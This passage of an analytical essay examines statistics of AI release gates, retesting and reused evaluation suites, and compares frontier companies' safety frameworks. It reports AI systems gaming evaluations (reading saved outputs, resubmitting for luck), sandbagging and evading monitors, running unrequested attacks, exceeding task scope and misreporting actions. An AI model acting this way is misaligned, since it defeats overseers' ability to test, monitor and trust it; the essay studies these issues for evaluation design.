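As expected, the pass-all rule fails more qualified students and passes fewer unqualified ones. It does worst in the last column, which corresponds to precision. This seems to contradict Pollanen's proof, but "qualified" means something different in each row. Yocarini applies each rule to the true scores to decide who is qualified, so in the last row a student must have a true score of at least 5.5 in every subject. Far fewer students meet that condition, which lowers precision. To compare a pass-all gate with an averaging rule, a developer should first define an acceptable candidate and then judge both rules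 by that definition.

The composition of the pool has the opposite effect when nearly everyone is qualified. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass three exams. They estimated that 2.3% of such students were unqualified, meaning they lacked the required knowledge or skills in at least one subject. Without resits, the pass-all rule would fail 82% of unqualified students and 3.5% of qualified ones. About 99.6% of those who pass would be qualified, but so would 64% of those who fail. Similarly, a developer whose candidates are nearly all acceptable could trust a cleared candidate, but would have to expect most of the candidates it holds back to be acceptable too.

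### Certifying a gate with labelled candidates

A developer can avoid relying on a model by testing the gate on candidates that it already knows to be acceptable or unacceptable from other evidence. It has to fix the evaluations, their thresholds and a shortlist of possible gates before it looks at the results. For each gate, it then counts how many candidates of each kind the gate clears and calculates two exact binomial bounds, an upper bound U on the false-clearance rate and a lower bound L on retention. The precision is then at least

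L/(L + Ω × U),

provided that the developer knows Ω, the number of unacceptable candidates per acceptable one in the pool the gate will screen. The labelled sample cannot provide that number if the developer itself chose how many candidates of each kind to include.

The developer can choose the most lenient gate whose guaranteed precision meets the target, but the guarantee has to allow for the fact that several gates were compared. With 20 gates there are 40 bounds, so if each has a 0.125% chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%.

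This certification requires very large samples when acceptable candidates are rare. If the gate clears none of N unacceptable candidates, the upper bound on the false-clearance rate is about 6.7/N at this confidence level. With 100 unacceptable candidates per acceptable one, a 99% precision target and a guaranteed retention of 30%, that bound must be at most 0.00003. Pollanen calculates that the developer would need to test the gate on about 221,000 unacceptable candidates, and the gate would have to clear none of them. With a guaranteed retention of 9.7%, the developer would need about 682,000. Testing a single gate chosen in advance would still require about 122,000 at 30% retention.

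The requirement is much smaller in a more balanced pool. If half the candidates are acceptable, a developer could certify 99% precision for one gate with 368 acceptable and 368 unacceptable candidates, as long as the gate classified them all correctly. Most developers could not collect even this many. The marketing system in Maiorano's study had just over 20 internal releases. If a developer had 20 acceptable and 20 unacceptable candidates and its gate classified all 40 correctly, the bounds would guarantee a precision of 83% in a balanced pool and only 5% in a pool with 100 unacceptable candidates per acceptable one.

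Checkpoints could increase the number of candidates, but checkpoints from the same training run don't count as independent observations. Pollanen also warns that pooling candidates from several releases helps only if the gate's error rates stay the same across releases. The developer also can't recalculate the bounds after each new candidate and stop as soon as they meet the target, because the guarantee holds only for a sample size fixed in advance.

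A developer with few releases could instead estimate plausible ranges for the error rates and correlations, and choose a gate that meets the target throughout those ranges. In the sweep of 500 checkpoints, a developer that considered latent correlations of 0.2 and 0.4 equally plausible could claim a precision of only 61.6% for its pass-all gate. The guarantee holds only if the data justify the ranges, which will be wide when there are few labelled candidates.

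Prompts are much easier to collect than candidates, and the earlier test with 299 prompts and no failures allowed needs no labelled candidates. But it covers only the kinds of failure the prompts can reveal. To find out how often models that pass are unacceptable for other reasons, the developer needs candidates it already knows to be acceptable or unacceptable.

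## What happens when failed candidates are retested

The joint pass rate applies to a single attempt. If candidates can be retested after failing, the developer eventually releases more of them than that rate suggests. With a joint pass rate of 60% and three independent attempts, a candidate fails every time with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%, so 93.6% of candidates eventually pass. Even with a joint pass rate of 10%, 65% would pass within ten independent attempts.

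After a failure, a developer can repeat the whole suite on the same model, repeat only the evaluations it failed, or change the model and submit the new version. This choice greatly affects how many unacceptable candidates pass.

### Repeating evaluations on the same model

Take ten independent evaluations that each pass 95% of acceptable candidates and 30% of unacceptable ones. The table assumes that reruns are independent too.

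| Retest rule | Acceptable candidates cleared | Unacceptable candidates cleared, per million |
|---|---|---|
| No retest | 59.9% | 6 |
| Whole suite, up to two attempts | 83.9% | 12 |
| Whole suite, up to three attempts | 93.5% | 18 |
| One retry of each failed evaluation | 97.5% | 1,190 |

Letting failed candidates repeat the whole suite once doubles the number of unacceptable candidates that get through. Letting them retry only the evaluations they failed multiplies that number by about 200, because they keep the passes they got by luck. The retry raises the miss rate of each evaluation from 30% to 51% (1 − 0.7²), a factor of 1.7, which compounds to about 200 over ten evaluations (1.7¹⁰). In a pool with 100 unacceptable candidates per acceptable one, retrying only the failed evaluations would lower precision from 99.9% to 89%.

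These figures are not forecasts, because a flaw in a model remains when the evaluation is rerun. Suppose 30% of unacceptable candidates have a flaw that the fraud evaluation never detects, and the other 70% have one that it always detects. The miss rate is then 30% however often the developer repeats the evaluation. False alarms can also persist. If an automated judge marks a candidate's harmless style as unsafe, the candidate will probably fail again with the same judge.

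Retesting changes the results less when most failures would recur, even if some are due to chance. Suppose that on each of the ten evaluations, 4% of acceptable candidates always fail and the rest fail about 1% of the time by chance. Among unacceptable candidates, 65% always fail and the rest fail one time in seven. The pass rates for a single attempt are still 95% and 30%. But one retry of each failed evaluation now raises retention from 59.9% to only 66%, and the gate clears 22 unacceptable candidates per million instead of the 1,190 it would clear if repeat attempts were independent. A developer could find out which assumption is closer to the truth by running the suite several times on a few models and counting how often the verdicts change.

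Testing conditions can also make the results of reruns correlated. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that shared caches or a provider outage can have this effect. If a cache returns the stored answers from the first run, the second run adds no information.

Whether a later pass should cancel an earlier failure depends on what caused the failure. It is reasonable to repeat a run that a server crash made invalid, but a model that takes a prohibited action has failed, even if it behaves well next time. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for testing business agents, therefore requires an agent to pass all of three to five trials of every scenario that concerns a safety rule. An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of runs would pass five trials in a row 59% of the time, but it would succeed 99% of the time if it needed only one pass in two tries.

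### Why a modified model must repeat the whole suite

Modifying a model can remove a persistent flaw, but it can also worsen the model's results on evaluations it had already passed. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) studied 32 models that researchers had modified to reduce one of three risks: harmful content, unfair treatment or leaks of private data. It compared each model with its original version on the other two risks, running each version five times.

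Of 166 comparisons, 83 showed a significant increase in another risk, 45 showed a significant decrease and 38 showed no clear change. If the modifications had no side effects, about eight comparisons would still look significant by chance. At least one other risk got worse in 29 of the 32 models.

The effect on other risks depended on the type of modification. Among the 18 models that Meng and colleagues modified themselves, changes meant to improve fairness raised other risks 22 times and lowered them 8 times, while changes meant to reduce harmful content raised other risks 9 times and lowered them 17 times.

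Further training of any kind may cause some of the damage. In four cases where another risk had risen, the researchers gave the original model a similar amount of training on maths problems instead. In one, compliance with requests for illegal acts rose by 56% after a fairness modification and by 20% after the maths training. In another, compliance rose by 35% after a privacy modification but fell by 6% after the maths training.

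The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and an increase in risk changes a verdict only if it moves the score across the threshold. Still, small chances of causing a new failure add up over a long suite. Suppose that, in a suite of ten evaluations, a modification always fixes the one that failed but has an independent 5% chance of causing a failure on each of the other nine. If the developer reran only the failed evaluation, 37% of the versions it cleared would fail at least one of the others.

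A weak evaluation may miss the damage even if the developer reruns it. One modified Mistral model was no more likely than the original to answer direct requests for private information. But when Meng and colleagues tried to extract real email addresses from its training data, their success rate was 60% higher than with the original.

Changes unrelated to safety also call for a full rerun. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that models became gradually easier to attack the longer they trained on maths or code. In the sweep by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, safety worsened at first and then improved. A developer therefore can't assume that a little more training is harmless, or that its effect on safety will follow an earlier trend.

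*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a gate that guards against some of these losses in successive versions of a small model. A new version must pass four checks on material it was not trained on, and a check that nobody ran counts as a failure. One check covers the test suites of all earlier releases, where accuracy must not drop by more than five percentage points. The checks concern accuracy, but a safety gate could use the same structure. It would also need a fixed limit, because a rule that only compared each version with the previous one could allow a four-point loss every time.

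### How a reused suite loses its value

A developer that submits many versions can pass by luck alone. Suppose a version passes if it answers at least 90% of 1,000 randomly drawn questions satisfactorily, and all the versions are equally safe, with a true rate of 88%. Each version then has a 2.7% chance of passing. If the developer submits 20 versions and each is tested on a new draw of questions, the chance that at least one passes is 42%.

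*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) measured this kind of luck on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap was within the margin of error of about 20 points, but a company that published only the higher score would benefit from it. The researchers also found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena measures users' preferences, not safety, but picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the reported score on any test.

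In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to improve small models' scores on safety benchmarks, and excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating. One common form of cheating was resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

A retested candidate may pass by luck, or because earlier verdicts gave the developer information about the test questions. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer that tested 50 modifications of a prediction model on the same 100 cases. The initial model was the best possible, so every modification made it worse. The developer learned only whether each modification was approved, and each test had an error level of 10%. In 75% of the simulations, the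 tests approved at least one inferior version. By the end, they indicated that accuracy (measured by the AUC) had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average. The simulated developer deliberately looked for modifications that suited the test cases, so the result is closer to a worst case than to ordinary practice.

Studies have found real systems that do much worse on new test items than on familiar ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the filter Qwen3Guard-8B was correct on 91.0% of 1,300 published prompts but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The new prompts were also harder, because they disguised harmful requests with an innocent context, so overfitting may explain only part of the gap. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers had adjusted it until it agreed with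 human labels on 80% of 15 cases. It agreed on 51.9% of the full set of 54 cases, which implies about 41% agreement on the 39 cases the developers had not used.

The same paper describes a more direct leak. Agents under test could read the saved outputs of earlier evaluations, and they scored 47 out of 47. Without access to those files, they scored 68.1%. A developer that reruns an evaluation should therefore first delete the records of previous runs from anywhere the model can reach.

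Training against evaluations can also bring real improvements. In a study by Chen and colleagues, agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks at once for each of ten problems, such as deception. The agents saw their scores but not the questions, and a method scored zero overall if it made no progress on even one benchmark. For every problem, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark. When the agents had only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. A developer therefore cannot tell whether a higher pass rate after repeated tuning reflects real improvement without running an evaluation that was not used in the tuning.

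### New questions for each attempt

The simplest protection is to draw new questions for every attempt. *Masked Erosion* (2026) studies agents that edit their own instructions and safeguards, and its gate tests each new version on a fresh batch of tasks. The study also reserves a final set of tasks that no gate uses, to check whether the versions that passed are really better.

Old questions are still useful for detecting the return of a known flaw. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, every failure found in use goes into a permanent collection, and developers may not remove a case just to make a version pass. But a model may have been trained to handle exactly these cases, so its success rate on them is weak evidence of how it handles others. A developer therefore needs new cases as well, and should report results on the two sets separately.

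Adding questions to an existing suite is only a partial substitute for a new one. As the question bank in Maiorano's study grew from 59 to 133 scenarios, the success rate stayed above the threshold but became harder to maintain. Maiorano considers this evidence against overfitting, but it could also have happened because the new scenarios were harder, even if the system had overfitted to the old ones. Comparing the system's success rates on old and new scenarios of similar difficulty would be a better test for overfitting.

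### Limiting the error over several attempts

A model can still pass by luck when each retest uses new items. In the earlier evaluation with 299 items and no failures allowed, a model with a true failure rate of 1% passes 5% of the time. With three attempts, each on new items, it passes at least once 14% of the time. Limiting the number of attempts caps this risk but doesn't bring it back to 5%.

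To keep the chance of clearing an unacceptable candidate across all attempts to at most 5%, the evaluator can divide that 5% error budget among the attempts. With three attempts, each is tested at the 1.67% level, which requires 408 items with no failures. As with a single attempt, a gate that requires passing every evaluation needs no further correction for the number of evaluations. The same division works for modified versions, limiting the chance of clearing any unacceptable version in the series to at most 5%.

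If the evaluator reuses the same items, dividing by the number of attempts may not be enough. Feng and colleagues point out that a developer can choose each modification in response to all the earlier verdicts. With T attempts there are 2ᵀ − 1 possible tests, or seven for three attempts and 32,767 for 15. If the developer stops after the first pass and learns only the verdicts, every later attempt follows only failures, so there are T possible tests and dividing by T is enough.

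When several versions in a longer series may be approved, Feng and colleagues recommend passing on the error budget of each approved version to later tests. In a simulation with 15 mostly beneficial updates, dividing the budget equally led to an average of two approvals, while their methods led to between 4.5 and 5.5.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

A *sequential test* lets the evaluator check the results after every response and stop at any time. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical methods, compares one form to betting. The evaluator bets against the claim that the model's failure rate is 1% or more, starting with a stake of 1. If the evaluator hopes to show a rate of 0.1%, each satisfactory response multiplies the stake by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

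If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.009 + 0.01 × 0.1, which is 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20. The model passes if the stake reaches 20, which takes 332 responses without a failure. The test continues after a failure, but each failure adds 255 responses to the number needed to pass. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that ordinary p-values lose their guarantee if the results influence when the evaluator stops.

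The table compares these rules for a single evaluation, with new items throughout. The last column assumes that every attempt with a fixed number of items uses all of them.

| Rule | Chance of passing at a 1% failure rate | Chance of passing at 0.1% | Average items used at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, 299 items, no failures allowed | 5% | 74% | 299 |
| Up to three attempts, 299 items each | 14% | 98% | 396 |
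| Up to three attempts, 408 items each | 5% | 96% | 591 |
| One attempt, 628 items, two failures allowed | 5% | 97% | 628 |
| Sequential test with no limit on items | At most 5% | 100% | About 445 |

One longer evaluation is about as good as three attempts that share an error budget. The sequential test needs fewer items on average, but it may run for a long time on a model that never passes, so the evaluator also needs a rule for giving up.

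This betting rule is a version of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that the two are identical when the evaluator chooses the best bet for the success rate it hopes to prove. A poor bet doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it can require more tasks. In their simulations, the average number of tasks needed ranged from about 15 to 404, depending on the bet.

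The guarantee fails if earlier results make the next success more likely than the limit allows. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of a system that either succeeds on every task or fails on every task, with equal probability. A test of whether its success rate exceeds 50% could multiply the stake by 1.5 after each success. Eight successes bring the stake to about 26, so the system passes half the time instead of at most 5%. Using several prompts from one template could cause a milder form of this error.

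The stake also goes back to 1 when the developer modifies the model, because the earlier responses came from a different model. If a developer plans to test up to ten versions and wants a total error of at most 5%, the stake must reach 200 for each version, which takes 586 responses without a failure.

### The order of evaluations

A pass-all gate makes the same decision in any order, because a single failure holds the candidate wherever it comes in the sequence. The order does affect the cost if the developer stops at the first failure. Suppose a candidate faces three independent evaluations:

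| Evaluation | Cost | Failure rate | Cost divided by failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated questions | $1,000 | 10% | $10,000 |
| Simulated agent tasks | $10,000 | 20% | $50,000 |
| Expert attackers | $100,000 | 40% | $250,000 |

The average cost per candidate is $82,000 in this order, since only 72% of candidates reach the expert attackers, and about $106,500 in the reverse order. The joint pass rate is 43.2% in both orders. When evaluations are independent, the cheapest order runs from the lowest to the highest value in the last column. A cheap evaluation that almost no candidate fails may therefore belong near the end. If the evaluations are correlated, the developer has to use the failure rate among candidates that passed the earlier evaluations.

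*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing an agent first on replays of known failures, then in simulations, then against attacks in an isolated environment, and then in a stage where it observes real work but cannot act. The agent reaches a small group of real users only after these stages. Running the stages in reverse would expose users to flaws that a replay could have found.

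A developer that stops testing at the first failed evaluation learns about only one failure at a time, so a candidate with three flaws may need three rounds of modification.

The order of the evaluations can change the release decision if it changes the verdicts. This could happen if an agent remembers an earlier evaluation, or if the developer modifies the model halfway through the suite. In the second case, no single version of the model has passed every evaluation.

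## How published release rules combine evaluations

In AI companies' published rules for their most capable models, evaluations of what a model can do usually determine which safeguards it needs, and people then judge whether those safeguards are good enough. These rules rarely work like the gates considered so far, which have fixed thresholds and count passes and failures. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reports in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

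The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), and the safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can choose to sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Framework | Main risk areas | Condition for going ahead | If the condition isn't met |
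|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Sufficient safeguards for every capability threshold the model has reached | More testing, more safeguards or a different form of release; company leaders decide |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | No fixed list of tests to pass; the company assesses the risks and reports on them | The company decides, partly in light of what competitors do |
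| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | An adequate safety argument for every critical capability level the model has reached | No general release until a governance body accepts the argument |
| EU code | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and other risks the developer identifies | Every identified risk and the overall risk are acceptable | Withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, assess again |

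None of the four specifies a target for the share of models released, or a limit on how often the process may clear an unacceptable model. None requires the developer to measure how strongly the results of different evaluations correlate.

### Every risk covered, in one of several ways

OpenAI defines two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of its three areas. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. Reaching a threshold means that a model is dangerous without safeguards, not that it has failed a safety test, and OpenAI may still release it with safeguards.

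OpenAI considers whether a malicious user could use the model to cause the harm and whether the model could cause it on its own. For each case, it lists claims that would make the risk acceptable. Against misuse, it can claim that users cannot get the model to help, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Each plausible known route to severe harm needs at least one claim that covers it.

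This resembles the two-level gates described earlier, with a 1-of-3 rule for each route and a pass-all rule across routes. The 1-of-3 rule makes sense when one true claim is enough to block the harm. For example, if only trustworthy people can use a model, it matters less whether the model would refuse a criminal. But the rule also gives reviewers several chances to make a mistake. If all three claims about a route are false, and reviewers have an independent 10% chance of accepting each one, they accept at least one 27% of the time.

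Developers can reduce this risk by using several safeguards at once, but the benefit depends on whether the safeguards fail together. If each of three safeguards stops 90% of attacks and they fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets through. That rises to one in ten if every attack that gets past the first safeguard also gets past the other two.

OpenAI recognises one such common cause of failure but does not quantify it. In its framework, it warns that a model with strong cyber skills and enough autonomy might bypass sandboxes (isolated test environments) and monitoring, which could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. If a model can undermine its safeguards, the argument for releasing it must hold despite that ability.

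The requirements also differ between areas. A model rated High for cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before external release and against misalignment before large-scale internal use. One rated High for self-improvement needs only security controls. OpenAI plans to choose an effectiveness measure and a threshold for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't specify the thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, objects that without a stated level of assurance the framework isn't much of a commitment.

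Google DeepMind's rule is closer to a pass-all gate. The company defines critical capability levels, at which a model without mitigations could pose a risk of severe harm, and uses early-warning tests meant to alert it before a model reaches one. For each level a model has reached, the company writes a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. A general release requires a governance body to find every case adequate first. As with OpenAI, the number of requirements depends on the model, since a model that reaches no level needs no safety case.

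Under the EU code, a developer must find each identified risk acceptable, with a safety margin. It must also find the overall risk acceptable, which the pass-all gates in earlier sections don't require. Suppose a developer identifies ten risks, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If the developer's limit is 0.1% for each risk and 0.5% overall, every risk is acceptable alone. But if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1%, twice the overall limit. If all ten would occur together or not at all, the chance is 0.1%, which is within the limit. Dependence between risks would therefore affect the decision, although the code lets developers estimate risks in words or scores instead of probabilities.

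### When the standard depends on competitors

Anthropic's original policy defined capability levels and the protections required at each. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, relies more on published plans and on reports about the risks of the company's models. It also separates what Anthropic commits to from what it recommends for the whole industry. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

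The same model with the same test results could therefore go ahead in one year but not in another. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic applies the policy and how other companies react. Some checks on Anthropic's own judgement have since grown stronger. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of shareholders, the power to request external reviews of the risk reports. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026.

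OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first find that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Candidates evaluated after such a change face different thresholds from earlier ones, so a pass rate measured before the change is weak evidence of the pass rate after it.

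### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose alternatives. The chief executive or their appointee makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

Even the capability ratings involve judgement. Every model covered by the framework takes a set of automated evaluations with thresholds chosen in advance. If it stays below all of them, the group may conclude that it doesn't need the safeguards for High or Critical models. If it crosses one, the group considers other evidence, such as the quality of the evaluation and expert opinion. If the automated evaluations miss a capability, the model may therefore avoid the stricter requirements altogether.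 OpenAI treats any one-time measurement of capability as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to get results from the same model.

In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit the EU code and a Californian law on frontier AI. OpenAI (2026) still described the older framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

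### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model until the company has specified suitable safeguards, and its example safeguards cover only the High level.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in some training of OpenAI's latest models, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements, and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.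 Outsiders can't tell from these dates whether OpenAI considered the halt binding while the rating was uncertain.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names two requirements for release. The safeguards had to prevent malicious use, and they had to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI concluded that Astra met both. The company published several test results comparing Astra with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

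| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses forbidden cyber requests that use tricks to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tries to attack the surrounding test infrastructure instead of solving its task | 56% | 0% |

OpenAI did not state a passing result for either test, so nobody outside the company can check whether Astra passed. The first result also shows why a single safeguard may not be enough. If an attacker tried ten different tricks and each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would work 59% of the time. OpenAI also relied on automated filters, monitoring and access restrictions, but didn't publish how often they all fail against the same attack.

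The announcement doesn't state how many tests OpenAI ran for the second result. As with the earlier evaluation of 299 items, the failure rate could still be as high as 1% after about 300 independent tests without a failure, or 10% after about 30.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the opposite ranking. The Next Web (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that an early version of Astra completed a simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked it to attack those targets, and AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters for the test. Both tests concern whether a model stays within its authorised task, yet Astra looks much safer than its predecessor in one and much more dangerous in the other. Desai and colleagues found the same problem with safety benchmarks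 that share a label. If a company used only one of these tests in its release rule, its decision could depend on which one it chose.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected, and it sometimes got past monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that most of this evidence came from tests in which Astra was told to evade its monitors, and that it violated restrictions less often overall.

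Astra became harder to monitor, so OpenAI would have held it back under a rule that no safety property may get worse. OpenAI could still have released it under a rule that every evaluation must meet a fixed minimum, provided Astra stayed above the minimum for monitoring, or under a rule that lets improvements elsewhere compensate for the decline. The published results aren't enough to distinguish between these last two rules.

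OpenAI offered two products based on the same underlying model and considered only one acceptable for general use. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the general version went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach paying ChatGPT customers within days. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber capabilities. When a company can restrict access in this way, the candidate for release is the model together with its safeguards and permitted users, and each combination has its own chance of passing.

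False alarms can still occur when access is restricted. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including the defense of computer systems. Astra's release would count as a success in a release rate even if the safeguards block some acceptable uses.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than a month later, OpenAI shelved the successor it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in two areas (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It did not reliably stay within the scope of its authorised task, and it did not always tell users accurately what it had done.

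Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model gave up less easily on difficult tasks, an improvement that OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised actions. This may be another case of conflicting evaluations. Training a model to keep going until it finishes a task may raise its score on a test of persistence but lower its score on a test of whether it stops to ask permission.

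The decision is consistent with a pass-all gate, since better results on persistence didn't make up for two shortfalls. But an averaging rule could have led to the same decision if the shortfalls were large or heavily weighted, and so could executives who looked at all the results and felt uneasy. An outsider would need to see OpenAI release a model that had failed a mandatory evaluation to rule out a pass-all gate, or hold back a model that had passed everything to show that OpenAI applies more than such a gate. Outsiders can't identify either case while the pass marks are private.

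The two areas also don't neatly match the three risk areas in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI's actual release requirements are probably broader than the framework. An outsider who calculated a joint pass rate from the framework's three areas alone would leave out the requirements that stopped this model.

### Why two decisions don't give a release rate

One of the two models was released and the other wasn't. If they were a random sample of OpenAI's candidates, an exact 95% confidence interval for the release rate would run from 1.3% to 98.7%. They aren't a random sample, because companies announce every major release, but an unreleased candidate usually becomes known only if the company had already planned its launch.

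CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November 2026 OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and rated the model Critical. Adding this later release would raise the count to two releases out of three, but the increase would mainly reflect which decisions get reported.

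The release rate also depends on what counts as a candidate. If OpenAI considered 20 checkpoints for each of the first two models and released one of the 40, the rate was 2.5% per checkpoint and 50% per named model. Neither the number of checkpoints nor the number that passed each evaluation is public. No major AI developer appears to publish such figures for its most capable models. Maiorano's record of more than 20 internal releases is unusual, but it covers a marketing system, which is a much smaller product.

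OpenAI has continued to change its approach since the two decisions. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, describes separate protections for three stages: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. A candidate may therefore fail long before anyone considers releasing it, and a release rate that counts only candidates at the last stage would leave out those failures.

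On 30 November OpenAI proposed that all leading developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross each new capability threshold. The first condition would be that people can monitor the model's behaviour well enough, according to the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна (2026), in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Monitorability got worse in GPT-6 Astra. If it became a mandatory requirement with a published threshold, improvements in other areas could no longer compensate for poor monitorability, and outsiders could check the result.

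### A medical system with two explicit targets

Medical regulators have already required an AI system to meet two targets at once, and both the targets and the results are published. The system, IDx-DR, examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the system on 900 people with diabetes. IDx-DR had to meet targets for both *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom it detects, and *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears.

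| Measure | Target | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | Above 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The FDA authorised the system in 2018. It was the first medical AI that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image.

Both targets are essential here because either one alone is easy to meet. A system that reported disease in every patient would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. For a given system, moving the cut-off at which it reports disease raises one measure and lowers the other, so a change that helps meet one target can make the other harder to meet, as with the earlier evaluations of harmful and harmless requests.

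Sensitivity is measured on patients with the disease and specificity on patients without it, so for one fixed system the two results are roughly independent. Among patients with complete data, the trial had 198 with the disease and about 620 without it. If the true sensitivity were 87.2% and the true specificity 90.7%, a repeat of the trial with the same numbers of patients would give a sensitivity above 85% about 81% of the time and a specificity above 82.5% almost always. The chance of exceeding both targets is therefore about 81%, and nearly all the risk of failure comes from sensitivity.

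The published interval for specificity lies entirely above its target, but the one for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial didn't rule out a true sensitivity below the target. If passing meant only that the measured value exceeded the target, a system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would pass about half the time. To rule out a true value of 85% or less with the usual statistical test, the trial would have needed a measured sensitivity of about 90%. Readers can check this because the targets, results and sample sizes are public, but the published figures for Astra don't allow the same check.

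Even this example provides no release rate, because one successful trial does not show how many earlier versions the company rejected or how many other systems failed similar trials.

### Approving a new version of a driverless car

Driverless-car companies face a problem more like that of AI developers, because they release new software often and can't test it in every situation. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, published its approach in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025). Before each release, reviewers assess the new software's remaining risk against several criteria, and a separate process then determines whether to approve it. Waymo presents the criteria as general guidance that other companies could adapt, so they aren't a complete set of numerical pass marks.

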